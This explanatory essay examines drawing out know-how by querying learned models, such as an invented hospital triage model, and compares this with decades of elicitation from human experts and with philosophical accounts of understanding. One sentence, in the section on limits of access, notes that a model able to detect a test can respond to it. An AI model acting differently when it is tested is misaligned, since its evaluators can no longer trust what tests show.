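# Questioning Learned Models at Scale as a Way to Draw Out Know-How

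## What a model allows that a human expert does not

Know-how, also called tacit knowledge, is skill that a person can use but may be unable to put into words. A nurse can pick out the patient in a waiting room who needs a doctor now, and a chess player can reject a move before working out why. Philosophers distinguish know-how from knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* contrasts knowing that Ithaca is in New York State with knowing how to play the piano or make a pie, and credits Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) with bringing the distinction under scrutiny.

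Knowledge elicitation uses organised methods, such as interviews, observation and sets of test cases, to get what an expert knows into a form others can use. The work is slow and has a long, mixed record, and until recently the expert was always a person.

A learned model is a program produced by training instead of being written rule by rule. Training adjusts a large collection of numbers, the weights, until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. The resulting skill is stored in the weights and is hard to read from them, but it is easy to give the model an input and see its output. One input together with its output is a query, and a person who can see only inputs and outputs has black-box access. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which presents software for running psychology experiments on language models (programs trained on text that produce text in reply), recommends learning about a model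 this way, through designed experiments and without looking inside.

In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department has a triage model that takes twenty yes/no findings about each new arrival, such as chest pain, sweating, fever and being over 65, and returns one of four urgency levels (routine, soon, urgent or immediate). The model learned from the records of past patients, and it performs well enough that the triage nurses, the practitioners in this case, would like to know what it has learned. They can do four things with it that they could never do with an experienced colleague.

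### Copying

A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has them can run copies on a hundred machines and work through a hundred cases at once. Every copy has exactly the skill of the original. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, call generative models, the kind that produce text or images, the easiest complex systems to study, partly because researchers can save a model's complete state and then alter a copy while the original stays intact. Brain researchers cannot do this, since "humans cannot be unperturbed".

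An expert can't be copied, and the closest substitute is to find more experts, whose skills differ somewhat. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) draws on a test in which 169 examiners compared prints of the sort left at crime scenes with prints from known people. When both prints came from the same finger, examiners mostly chose between declaring a match and calling the comparison inconclusive, and at least 90% of them made the same choice on only 73% of the pairs. When the prints came from different fingers, that level of agreement was reached on 56% of the pairs. A long questionnaire split among fifty examiners therefore gives partial information about fifty different sets of skills and a complete picture of none. The test involved 17,121 presentations of image pairs, and an ordinary computer running the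 triage model would get through that many cases in seconds.

### Resetting

Speed is convenient, but resetting matters more, because it makes visible something that with people stays hidden.

The statistician Paul Holland gave the difficulty its standard form. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a unit $u$, which might be a person or a plot of land, and two treatments, $t$ and $c$. Write $Y_t(u)$ for the response if the unit gets $t$ and $Y_c(u)$ for the response if the same unit gets $c$. The effect of $t$ on that unit, relative to $c$, is

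$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

and nobody can observe both terms. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent that year on the old one. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Now let the unit be an experienced nurse, and let $c$ and $t$ be two versions of a case that differ in one finding. If she judges $c$ first, she may recognise the case when she comes to $t$, work out what the interviewer changed, and answer so as to look consistent or to show that she noticed. Later questions cannot recover the answer she would have given to $t$ had she not seen $c$.

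Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to give $t$ to some people and $c$ to others and compare averages, which tells us something about nurses in general but little about this nurse. The other is to assume that the response to $c$ does not depend on when one measures it, and that exposure to $c$ does not affect the later response to $t$. People make these assumptions when they flick a light switch to see what it does, but they would stop making them if the light had been going on and off by itself.

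The assumption about traces is shaky for people, because some remember their earlier answers. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) repeated a survey question after about twenty minutes and 127 questions, and 60% of respondents could reproduce their earlier answer. Much of that is stable opinion or lucky guessing, and the study estimates the share due to memory alone at 17%. A one-minute task meant to disrupt recall made no difference. Waiting longer helps, but *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) found that some members of a German panel still remembered their answers after four months, though most did not. It also cites earlier work suggesting that two weeks may be too short.

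Radiologists have the same trouble with images. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 68 experiments in which readers might have recognised a scan from an earlier viewing. The median gap between viewings was 14 days, but research cited in the review found that conscious memory of the images took 50 days to fade. The neuroradiologists in *Bringing light to the reading room*, a comparison of bright and dim reading rooms, waited more than six months between viewings. With gaps of seven weeks, showing one radiologist ten versions of a single case would take over a year.

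A model with fixed weights satisfies Holland's assumptions by construction. If the program returns to its starting state between running version $c$ and version $t$, the first run can't affect the second, so their order makes no difference. Holland warned that such assumptions are usually untestable, but here a sceptic can test them by running the cases in reverse order and comparing the answers.

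Resetting a language model means starting a new conversation, because everything said earlier in a conversation becomes part of the input to the next reply. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested Vicuna with a single item per session, which made fillers unnecessary. Fillers are unrelated items that psychologists use to keep one question from affecting the next. ChatGPT sessions were hard to obtain, so the researchers put many items into each one, as they would with a human volunteer, and had to include fillers.

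### Changing one detail

Fresh answers make it possible to compare two cases that are identical but for one thing. A counterfactual pair is two queries that differ in one chosen respect, so that a researcher can trace any difference in output to it. Here is one from the triage model:

| Finding | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | yes | yes |
| Sweating | no | **yes** |
| Fever | no | no |
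| Over 65 | no | no |
| The other sixteen findings | no | no |
| **Urgency level returned** | **soon** | **immediate** |

Only sweating differed between the two columns, so it made the difference in this case. If chest pain were "no" in both columns, the same switch might change nothing. The comparison is evidence only about the model, and no number of queries can show whether sweating patients with chest pain really are in more danger.

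*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of how neurons inside a network influence one another, explains the reasoning behind such pairs. Scientists who intervene on the world are usually testing a causal structure they do not know. A counterfactual question asks what one quantity would have been in a particular observed case if another had been different. A trained network's wiring and weights fix its whole causal structure, so we can compute the answer by changing the input and running it through the unchanged network. An expert who is asked "what would you have said if the patient had been sweating?" is likely to guess, and already knows from the question which detail the interviewer cares about.

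The method has its own problems. A questioner with twenty tick-boxes can easily create a patient who is unconscious and also reports a headache, and the model will still return a level, though it may mean very little. Written cases are worse, because adding a sentence about sweating also makes the case longer and perhaps more alarming in tone, so the two versions differ in more than the one symptom.

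### Repeating

Asking the same question again helps show whether an answer was a fluke, but this is hard to do with people. Ulery's team sent 72 of the fingerprint examiners 25 pairs each that they had judged about seven months before, without telling them. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". These rates are useful for the group, but each examiner gave only two answers on each repeated pair, which is too few to distinguish someone who would say "match" every time from someone who would say it two times in three.

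It is also unclear whether waiting before asking a person again makes the answers more independent. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014), students guessed the answers to eight factual questions and then guessed again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a student's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, which fits the idea that a person's answer is a draw from a spread of possible answers. If waiting made the second draw more independent, averaging should have helped more after three weeks. Compared with the first guess alone, averaging reduced squared error by practically the same amount after three weeks (50) as with no delay (48), though the gain over the second guess was larger after the delay. The instructions asked for a *different* second guess, so this was not quite the same as simply repeating the question.

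The triage model returns one level for each set of findings, so repeating a case only checks that the equipment works. A language model, by contrast, assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text at each step and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different replies. Repeating the question shows how often each reply occurs. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* reports a thousand runs of each item, enough to estimate a proportion to within about three percentage points.

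Suppose we give a language model cases A and B, written as prose, 1,000 times each, and it returns "immediate" 520 times for A and 910 times for B. The added sweating has a large effect. But someone who ran each case only once would see no difference in whether the model returned "immediate" about half the time.

Repeating a question shows which answers are stable and which arose by chance, but not which are right. When the fingerprint examiners had wrongly excluded a true match, they repeated the mistake in 30% of cases.

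### Where the access falls short

Holland's flickering light has a close counterpart in the systems that run language models. Identical requests often get different replies even when random choice is turned off, so that the model always takes the most probable next piece of text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to a large open model with random choice turned off and getting 80 different replies. All thousand were the same up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

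The replies differ because computers round as they add, so the order of additions can alter the last digits of a sum. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change that order. Other users' traffic can therefore change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. When the company rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all thousand replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the processors also matter, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so a tiny early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

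A worse problem, for anyone who does not hold the weights, is that the model may change. Holtzman and his co-authors complained in 2023 that companies' hosted models changed from day to day and were often retired, and that even versions meant to be stable seemed to drift. Companies also quietly fixed behaviour they disliked, so publishing one test could spoil the next. These examples are old, but the reasoning still applies, because a researcher with only black-box access cannot verify that the same model answered both questions in a pair. Holtzman and his co-authors' remedy is to work with models whose weights are public.

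They also counted the lack of observer effects as an advantage of generative models, because the same input gets the same treatment no matter who types it or why. But they warn that the wording of a test can reveal what the experimenter expects. A model capable enough to detect that a question looks like a test can also respond to that.

Finally, many deployed systems are more than a set of weights. Some keep notes from earlier conversations, search the web, or write to a database. Suppose the hospital lets its triage model consult patient records and update itself from the nurses' corrections. A query on Monday may then change the system that answers Tuesday's query, and a proper reset has to restore the notes, the records and everything else the system can change. A reset can't undo a message the system has already sent to a doctor. The argument for resetting applies to a fixed copy with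 no outside connections, and it weakens with each connection added.

### A table of answers

In the best case, the nurses would have a frozen copy of the triage model and unlimited queries. They could then run every possible combination of findings and record the results in a table of just over a million rows. The table would be a complete input-output map, which shows what the model returns in each case but not why.

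Holtzman and colleagues have a neat way of showing what is wrong with it. They score a proposed rule $B$ about a model $M$ by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's output:

$$I(M;B) = H(M) - H(M \mid B)$$

Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the output, in bits, before one consults the rule, and $H(M \mid B)$ is what remains afterwards. For a model with no randomness, the top-scoring rule is simply a copy of all the model's outputs. It predicts everything and, as they say, brings nobody closer to explaining the model. They call it degenerate. Their repair is to charge each rule for its length, looking for the $B$ that minimises

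$$|C(B)| + \alpha\, H(M \mid B)$$

where $|C(B)|$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the remaining uncertainty counts. "Chest pain with sweating is immediate" does well on this measure if it holds across most of the table, and a nurse can carry it in her head.

A rule found by questioning a model is still a rule about the model, so if it matches the model perfectly, it will reproduce the model's mistakes. To have usable understanding, a nurse must also be able to predict new cases, act well when the computer is down, and tell when the model's advice will fail. It is unclear whether questioning at this scale can give her that understanding or only fill in a table of the model's answers.

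## What was learned by questioning human experts

Researchers spent decades drawing know-how out of people before they had models to question. Some asked experts to explain what they do. Others gave experts many cases to judge and looked for a rule that fit their answers, much as researchers now do with models on a far larger scale.

### Asking for an explanation

In the 1980s and 1990s, builders of expert systems wanted know-how as if-then rules that their programs could apply to reach conclusions. Zou and Xu, in *BC Protocol* (2026), describe how the builders got these rules. In a structured interview, the questioner works through prepared questions about how the expert decides. In thinking aloud, the expert talks while doing the task. In the Critical Decision Method, the questioner takes the expert back through a past decision made under pressure to reconstruct the reasoning.

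These methods depend on experts being able to say what matters, and experts leave things out. With experience, people come to recognise at once what they used to work out step by step. Zou and Xu explain that when experts are asked for their reasons, they give the conclusion and skip whatever now seems obvious. A triage nurse might offer the rule "chest pain with sweating is immediate" and never mention that she had also noticed the patient's colour. The methods are also laborious. Cho, Funk and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) that somebody has to analyse and organise what the expert said before anyone else can use it. An expert system could apply only the rules its builders had collected, so collecting rules held up the rest of the work.

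In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) compared a psychologist's explanation of his judgements with the judgements themselves. The psychologist, "D", rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. In a long interview, D said that he looked for an overall pattern, in which some scores mattered mainly when they were extreme and others counted only in pairs. Hoffman turned this description into an equation and chose its weights to fit D's judgements. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with those judgements. (Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one.) A weighted sum of the eight scores, without any of D's patterns, reached 0.91. D had also overestimated how much the pairs affected his judgements. Hoffman warns against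 concluding much from one psychologist.

### Policy capturing

The weighted sum came from a method called policy capturing. As *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes it, respondents judge a series of made-up scenarios that differ in the information they contain. The pieces of information are called cues. Suppose a nurse reads eighty invented patients, each described by the same twenty findings, and gives each an urgency score $J$. Regression then finds the weights $b$ that bring a sum of the cues $X$ as close as possible to her scores:

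$$J \approx b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_{20}X_{20}$$

The weights are her "policy", and she has not had to explain anything.

*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* applied the method to Irish family doctors assessing chronic back pain. On average, a doctor's equation accounted for 78% of the variation in their judgements of current severity and 71% in their judgements of the risk of future disability. Mobility and current pain counted for more in judging severity, while the patient's motivation counted for more in judging future risk.

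A person can judge only a limited number of cases. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks. Participants made 88 judgements each on average, and between 25 and 91 in the middle half of the tasks. Five decades of this research produced almost 320,000 judgements, less than a third of the number of rows in the triage model's complete table.

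Having so few answers limits how many weights an equation can contain. A nurse's 88 judgements might support rough estimates of twenty weights, one for each finding. But twenty findings also form 190 pairs, and any pair might matter in combination, as chest pain and sweating did in the triage model. 88 answers are too few to estimate another 190 weights. Leaving out the pairs may matter little if experts use only a small part of the information available to them. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) found that family doctors could take only a limited amount of information into account when prescribing or estimating the risk of heart disease.

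### The lens model

An equation that predicts an expert's judgements does not show whether the expert is right. To connect the two, researchers used an idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A nurse can't directly see whether a patient is in danger, so she has to judge it through cues, as if through a lens. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes the model as symmetrical, with the environment on one side and the person on the other. A researcher can fit one weighted sum of the cues to the truth and another to the judgements, and then compare them. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Brunswik's student Hammond with bringing the lens model to clinical judgement and introducing its equation:

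$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, applied the equation to the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based only on each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which served as the correct answer. The values below are averages over the 29 psychologists.

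| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | Accuracy: the correlation between the judgements and the truth | 0.28 |
| $R_e$ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.46 |
| $R_s$ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements | 0.77 |
| $G$ | The correlation between the predictions of those two sums, which is high when the clinician's weights resemble the ones that work | 0.68 |
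| $C$ | The correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, which is above zero when the clinician picks up something real that a weighted sum misses | 0.08 |

The two square roots come to 0.89 and 0.64, so the equation gives

$$(0.68 \times 0.46 \times 0.77) + (0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64) \approx 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29$$

This figure is slightly above the 0.28 in the table because the entries are rounded averages. Much of the clinicians' trouble came from the difficulty of the task, since even the best weighted sum of the 11 scores reached only 0.46.

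### When the equation beats the expert

Goldberg then tested replacing each clinician with that clinician's own equation. An equation applies its weights the same way every time, so $R_s$ becomes 1, the second term disappears, and accuracy is $G R_e$, or 0.31. The switch loses the 0.05 that came from reading patterns and gains about 0.07 from perfect regularity. The net gain is small, but 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the clinicians they came from, even though they had been fitted only to the clinicians' judgements, with no information about the diagnoses. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

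Karelaia and Hogarth found the same pattern across their 259 tasks, with a mean accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of them. They calculated the models' accuracy as $G R_e$, and they caution that only a test on new cases can settle how well such models do. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.

Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired or distracted, which adds random error that can only make them less accurate. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings supports this. Averaging cancels much of the random error, and the averaged ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical equation. An equation fitted to the average did not improve on it, scoring 0.33.

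The equation therefore applies the clinician's existing knowledge more consistently, but it also keeps the clinician's mistakes, including any that the whole profession shares. The clinician's particular weights may not be necessary, because *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that equally weighted sums can beat clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome. In Goldberg's data, an actuarial formula that added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, ahead of every clinician and every clinician's equation.

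Ashton (2000) reviewed the research on how consistently experts judge the same case when they see it twice, and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Hoffman had two people judge the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then repeat the task several days later. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.88 for one person and 0.84 for the other. For one of them, a weighted sum of the information correlated with the judgements at 0.95, higher than the correlation between that person's own two rounds.

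Many studies report $R_s$ as "consistency" (its mean was 0.80 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data), but it measures how well a weighted sum fits a person's judgments. A nurse who followed an intricate rule perfectly would therefore get a low $R_s$. After allowing for differences between tasks, experts had a higher $R_s$ than novices but were no more accurate.

### Do experts know their own weights?

Hoffman also asked his judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much each had mattered. One judge's points agreed well with the fitted weights. The other judge's points differed considerably from the weights for three of the nine pieces of information, even though the equation had predicted that judge's decisions almost perfectly. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing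 policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a 2024 study of how parents choose schools, the correlation between the weights people report and the weights their choices reveal is typically between 0.40 and 0.70.

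Newer studies have found people's self-knowledge to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

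Morris and colleagues fault research from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds the results. Only 40% of their participants did so, and the others took shortcuts. If researchers fit a weighted sum to the choices of someone who took a shortcut, that person's accurate self-report may look wrong. Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who tried to work out the weights. The observers did worse than the participants, which suggests that introspection can add something to a record of inputs and outputs. However, the participants were ordinary people following their own tastes, and an expert's judgement of a patient may be harder to introspect on.

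Experts may not gain much from seeing their own weights. Karelaia and Hogarth looked at experiments in which people practised a judgement task and received different kinds of feedback. They found no evidence that telling people their own weights improved performance, but telling them how the cues related to the outcome helped them learn.

### Predicting a judge without describing one

Hoffman's paper takes its title from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. In the same way, he argued, an equation can describe a judge correctly at one level and leave open how the judge gets from information to judgement. Suppose that $X + Y$ predicts somebody's judgements from two positive scores. Then so does

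$$\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

because the two expressions always give the same number. No further cases could show which calculation, if either, goes on in the judge's head.

Regression weights can also mislead. In another of Hoffman's examples, the first cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgements, the second has no correlation with them, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.566. The second would get that weight even if the judge had never seen it, because it helps the equation correct for irrelevant variation in the first. To fix this, Hoffman multiplied each weight by the cue's correlation with the judgements and rescaled the products, which gives 1 and 0 here. A questioner who constructs the cases can instead vary the cues independently, though some of the resulting cases may be implausible.

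An equation fitted to a person's answers can outperform that person even when it has the wrong form. Goldberg recounts a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned a rule about objects that differed in size, shape and colour. They saw all 180 combinations repeatedly, with feedback. The rule depended on how the features combined, so no weighted sum could represent it correctly. One person reached an accuracy of 0.84, and a weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89. Goldberg's clinicians may also have combined scores in a more complex way than a weighted sum. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed the same data and found that equations that also used the spread of scores within a patient's profile fitted the clinicians' judgements better than the weighted sum.

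The same doubt applies to a surrogate model, a simple, readable model fitted to the answers of a complicated one. A surrogate that agrees with the triage model on every patient may still reach its answers in a different way. More queries can rule out surrogates that disagree with the model on some patients, which is more than Hoffman could do with 100 profiles, but they cannot distinguish between two surrogates that always give the same answers.

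### Getting know-how from records of expert replies

Cho and colleagues instead had a language model read examples of experts' work and write out the method behind them. The examples were extracts from online mathematics tutoring sessions with children in first to fifth grade. Each extract ended with a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, one from the novice tutor in the session and one that an experienced teacher wrote afterwards. The researchers gave 320 of these extracts with their replies to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

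The comparison was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. In this framework, the tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy and decides on the intention behind it, using a list of options at each step.

The researchers then randomly assigned people who had never tutored mathematics to receive different guidance, or none. Each person wrote replies to five new mistakes. The analysis covered 456 people. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers measured how far the novices' average score fell below the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

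| Guidance given to the novices | Gap behind the experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any tutoring sessions | 0.48 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the sessions and replies | −0.09 |

The steps drawn from the replies scored about half a point higher than the interview framework, a statistically significant difference. The second row shows that GPT-4o's general knowledge of teaching was not enough to produce the gain.

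The improvement was mostly in tone. Novices who had the extracted steps scored 0.82 points closer to the experts on caring than those with the interview framework, but did not differ significantly from them on usefulness. The extracted steps called for acknowledging the pupil's effort first, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Good try". In the interview framework, encouragement was one option in a long list. Part of the difference may therefore come from how the guidance was laid out, and a shorter, more direct version of the interviewed experts' advice might have done better.

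The scoring is another weakness, since a language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies and no pupil saw them. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample of 40 replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main pattern also held when a model from another company, xAI's Grok, did the scoring.

In a companion experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and general tutoring tips from a college website scored about as well overall as the extracted steps. The tips scored higher on caring but lower on usefulness, which suggests that the expert replies contributed something specific to teaching mathematics. The result also depended on which model extracted the steps, since those from Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, led to worse replies than the interview framework did. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the novices' improvement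 lasted beyond the session.

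## When knowing the answers counts as understanding

When the novice tutors could see GPT-4o's steps, they wrote replies that scored about as well as an expert's, but they may have understood teaching no better than before. The nurses would be in a similar position if they had the complete table of the triage model's answers. Some philosophers of science would say a nurse had a kind of understanding once she could use the table to work out how the answer changes from case to case. Others would say she lacked it even if she had memorized every row.

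### Answering what-if questions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Something explains a storm if the storm would have been different had somebody been able to change that thing. Falling air pressure passes this test. A falling barometer needle predicts the storm well but fails, because pushing the needle back up doesn't change the weather.

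In *External representations and scientific understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015) explain what people gain from models by treating understanding as an ability. A person understands something to the extent that she can correctly infer how it would differ under other conditions. Feeling that she understands it doesn't prove that she can. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which two kinds of counters represent two groups of residents. A counter moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. By changing how many count as "too few" and running the model again, we find that even a mild preference for similar neighbours can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The checkerboard is not an accurate picture of a city, but Kuorikoski and Ylikoski argue that a model with false assumptions can still provide true explanations.

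On this view, questioning a model supplies a great deal of understanding, but of the model rather than the patient. The triage table contains 10,485,760 pairs of rows that differ in a single finding, and each pair answers a what-if question about the model. If a nurse wiped the forehead of the sweating patient with chest pain and ticked "no" for sweating, the model would lower the urgency from "immediate" to "soon". The patient's heart would be in the same state, because the sweating is a sign of the problem and not its cause. The table can make her very good at answering what-if questions about the model and still leave her unable to answer the ones she cares about, such as what would happen if this patient waited another hour.

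It's also unclear who has the ability. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat modelling as extended cognition, in which a person and an external aid can form one reasoning system, as someone doing long division does with pencil and paper. This helps explain how scientists learn by manipulating a model they could never run in their heads. It also implies that the nurse and the table together may understand the triage model when the nurse alone does not.

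That seems reasonable if she chooses which cases to compare and draws conclusions from them. If she only types in twenty findings and reads off a level, she contributes little beyond entering the data. When the computer goes down, the system that had the understanding no longer exists. *Dissecting Explanatory Power* (2010), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, counts how easily people can follow an explanation among its virtues. That is a reason to prefer a short rule to a million rows, even though the rows cover more questions.

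### Getting the feel of an opaque model

Johannes Lenhard's *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006) starts from a simulation of a nickel tip touching a gold surface, which the physicist Uzi Landman and his colleagues built atom by atom. When they pulled the tip away, the gold atoms stretched into a thin wire, which nobody had expected. The researchers knew the laws they had programmed, but no one could follow the calculation from those laws to the wire. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque, meaning that its user does not know all the steps that matter to the result.

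Lenhard argues that people can still get a practical grasp of such a system by running it many times under different conditions and learning what it tends to do and how to make it do something else. A nurse who spent an afternoon doing this with the triage model might notice that fever rarely changes the answer and that sweating matters mainly alongside chest pain. After a few hundred cases, she might start to guess the level before the model gave it.

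This is a real skill, and copying and resetting make it much easier to acquire. But Landman's simulation was built on physics that other experiments had tested. The triage model contains only patterns that fitted the hospital's records, so someone who develops a feel for the model might still misjudge patients.

Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory only if the theory is intelligible to them, which takes more than familiarity. He defines intelligibility as the value scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that help them use it. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), he and Dennis Dieks proposed a test: a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. For example, if we know that a gas consists of moving molecules, we can see without an equation that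 heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder.

The triage table fails this check because a nurse can't use one row to predict the next. The rule "Chest pain is more worrying when the body shows signs of shock" does much better, because she can see at once what it implies for a patient who is pale and clammy. The result also depends on who is using the theory, since a rule that is obvious to a cardiologist may mean nothing to a trainee. Lenhard's and de Regt's views are closer than they first appear, because someone who has worked with a simulation for long enough can also see roughly what it will do without running it. But she may lack an idea that she can apply to a case the simulation doesn't cover.

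### The link to the patients

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the worry about opacity is largely misplaced. In her view, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a learned model to a phenomenon is mainly what stops people from understanding the phenomenon through the model. She calls this lack "link uncertainty". Two of her examples are opaque classifiers that work from photographs but differ in how much evidence supports the link. One learned to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, and dermatologists already had plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is connected to cancer. The other learned to guess people's sexual orientation from their faces, and its makers' explanation of how it could do so had little support.

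In the triage case, doctors know why a failing heart can make a patient sweat, so a rule about chest pain and sweating has independent support. Suppose the queries also show that the model lowers the urgency of feverish patients over 65. The reason might be biological, or it might be that a local care home sends in every resident with a fever. Ten million more queries would not settle this, but checking the admission records might. Until someone does, the model provides what Sullivan calls a how-possibly explanation, an account of what might be going on, which can still be useful as a list of things to check.

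Michael Tamir and Elay Shech replied in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* that examining how a network's intermediate layers organise information can improve our understanding of the phenomenon being modelled. They also think "link uncertainty" conflates missing evidence about the world with a model's poor representation of its subject. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, grants that learned models differ from traditional ones because they are driven by data rather than by a theory or hypothesis, but still considers them a way to gain understanding.

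Other critics object that her claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. They argue that if understanding means being able to explain why a patient is in danger, we can't get it from a model we don't understand.

This objection has some force, but Sullivan does not say that we can know nothing about the model. Sullivan later says that the inner details matter less than the high-level features the model relies on. Counterfactual pairs are a good way to find those features, so questioning can provide part of the understanding, but medical evidence has to provide the rest.

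The amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of being wrong. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that greater risk requires both stricter checks of the model against the world and more transparency within the model. A nurse could reasonably require less evidence for a rule about who gets a blanket than for one about who waits three hours with chest pain.

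### Skill that a list leaves out

Ryle had a more basic objection to turning know-how into statements. In *The Concept of Mind* he attacked the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. People can also consult a rule well or badly. If doing that well required another rule, that rule would require a third, and so on, and nobody would ever act. A nurse who has memorised every true statement about triage still has to see which of them fits the patient in front of her.

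Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson answered in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can use knowledge without consulting it first. Someone opening a door uses her knowledge that turning the handle will open it, without needing to recite this to herself. They argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is also knowledge of a fact, namely that a certain way is a way for oneself to ride it. But they add that the rider must grasp this fact in a practical way, and it is hard to see how reading a printed rule could guarantee that. So even if know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, their reply gives little reason to expect the nurse to gain much of it from a list.

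Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made a related point in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side on which she is falling, and stays up by following a curve with

$$\text{curvature} \propto \frac{\text{angle of imbalance}}{\text{speed}^2}$$

Hardly any cyclist knows the physical rule for keeping a bicycle balanced, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. As Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell."

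The AI researcher Donald Michie accepted much of this but drew a more hopeful conclusion. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) reported that tests at his Edinburgh laboratory showed that the more complex a skill is, the less of it experts can put into words. Experts still teach apprentices, mostly by showing them examples in a carefully chosen order. Michie suggested that a program might learn to ride a bicycle from recordings of a person riding one, even if the rider couldn't explain how.

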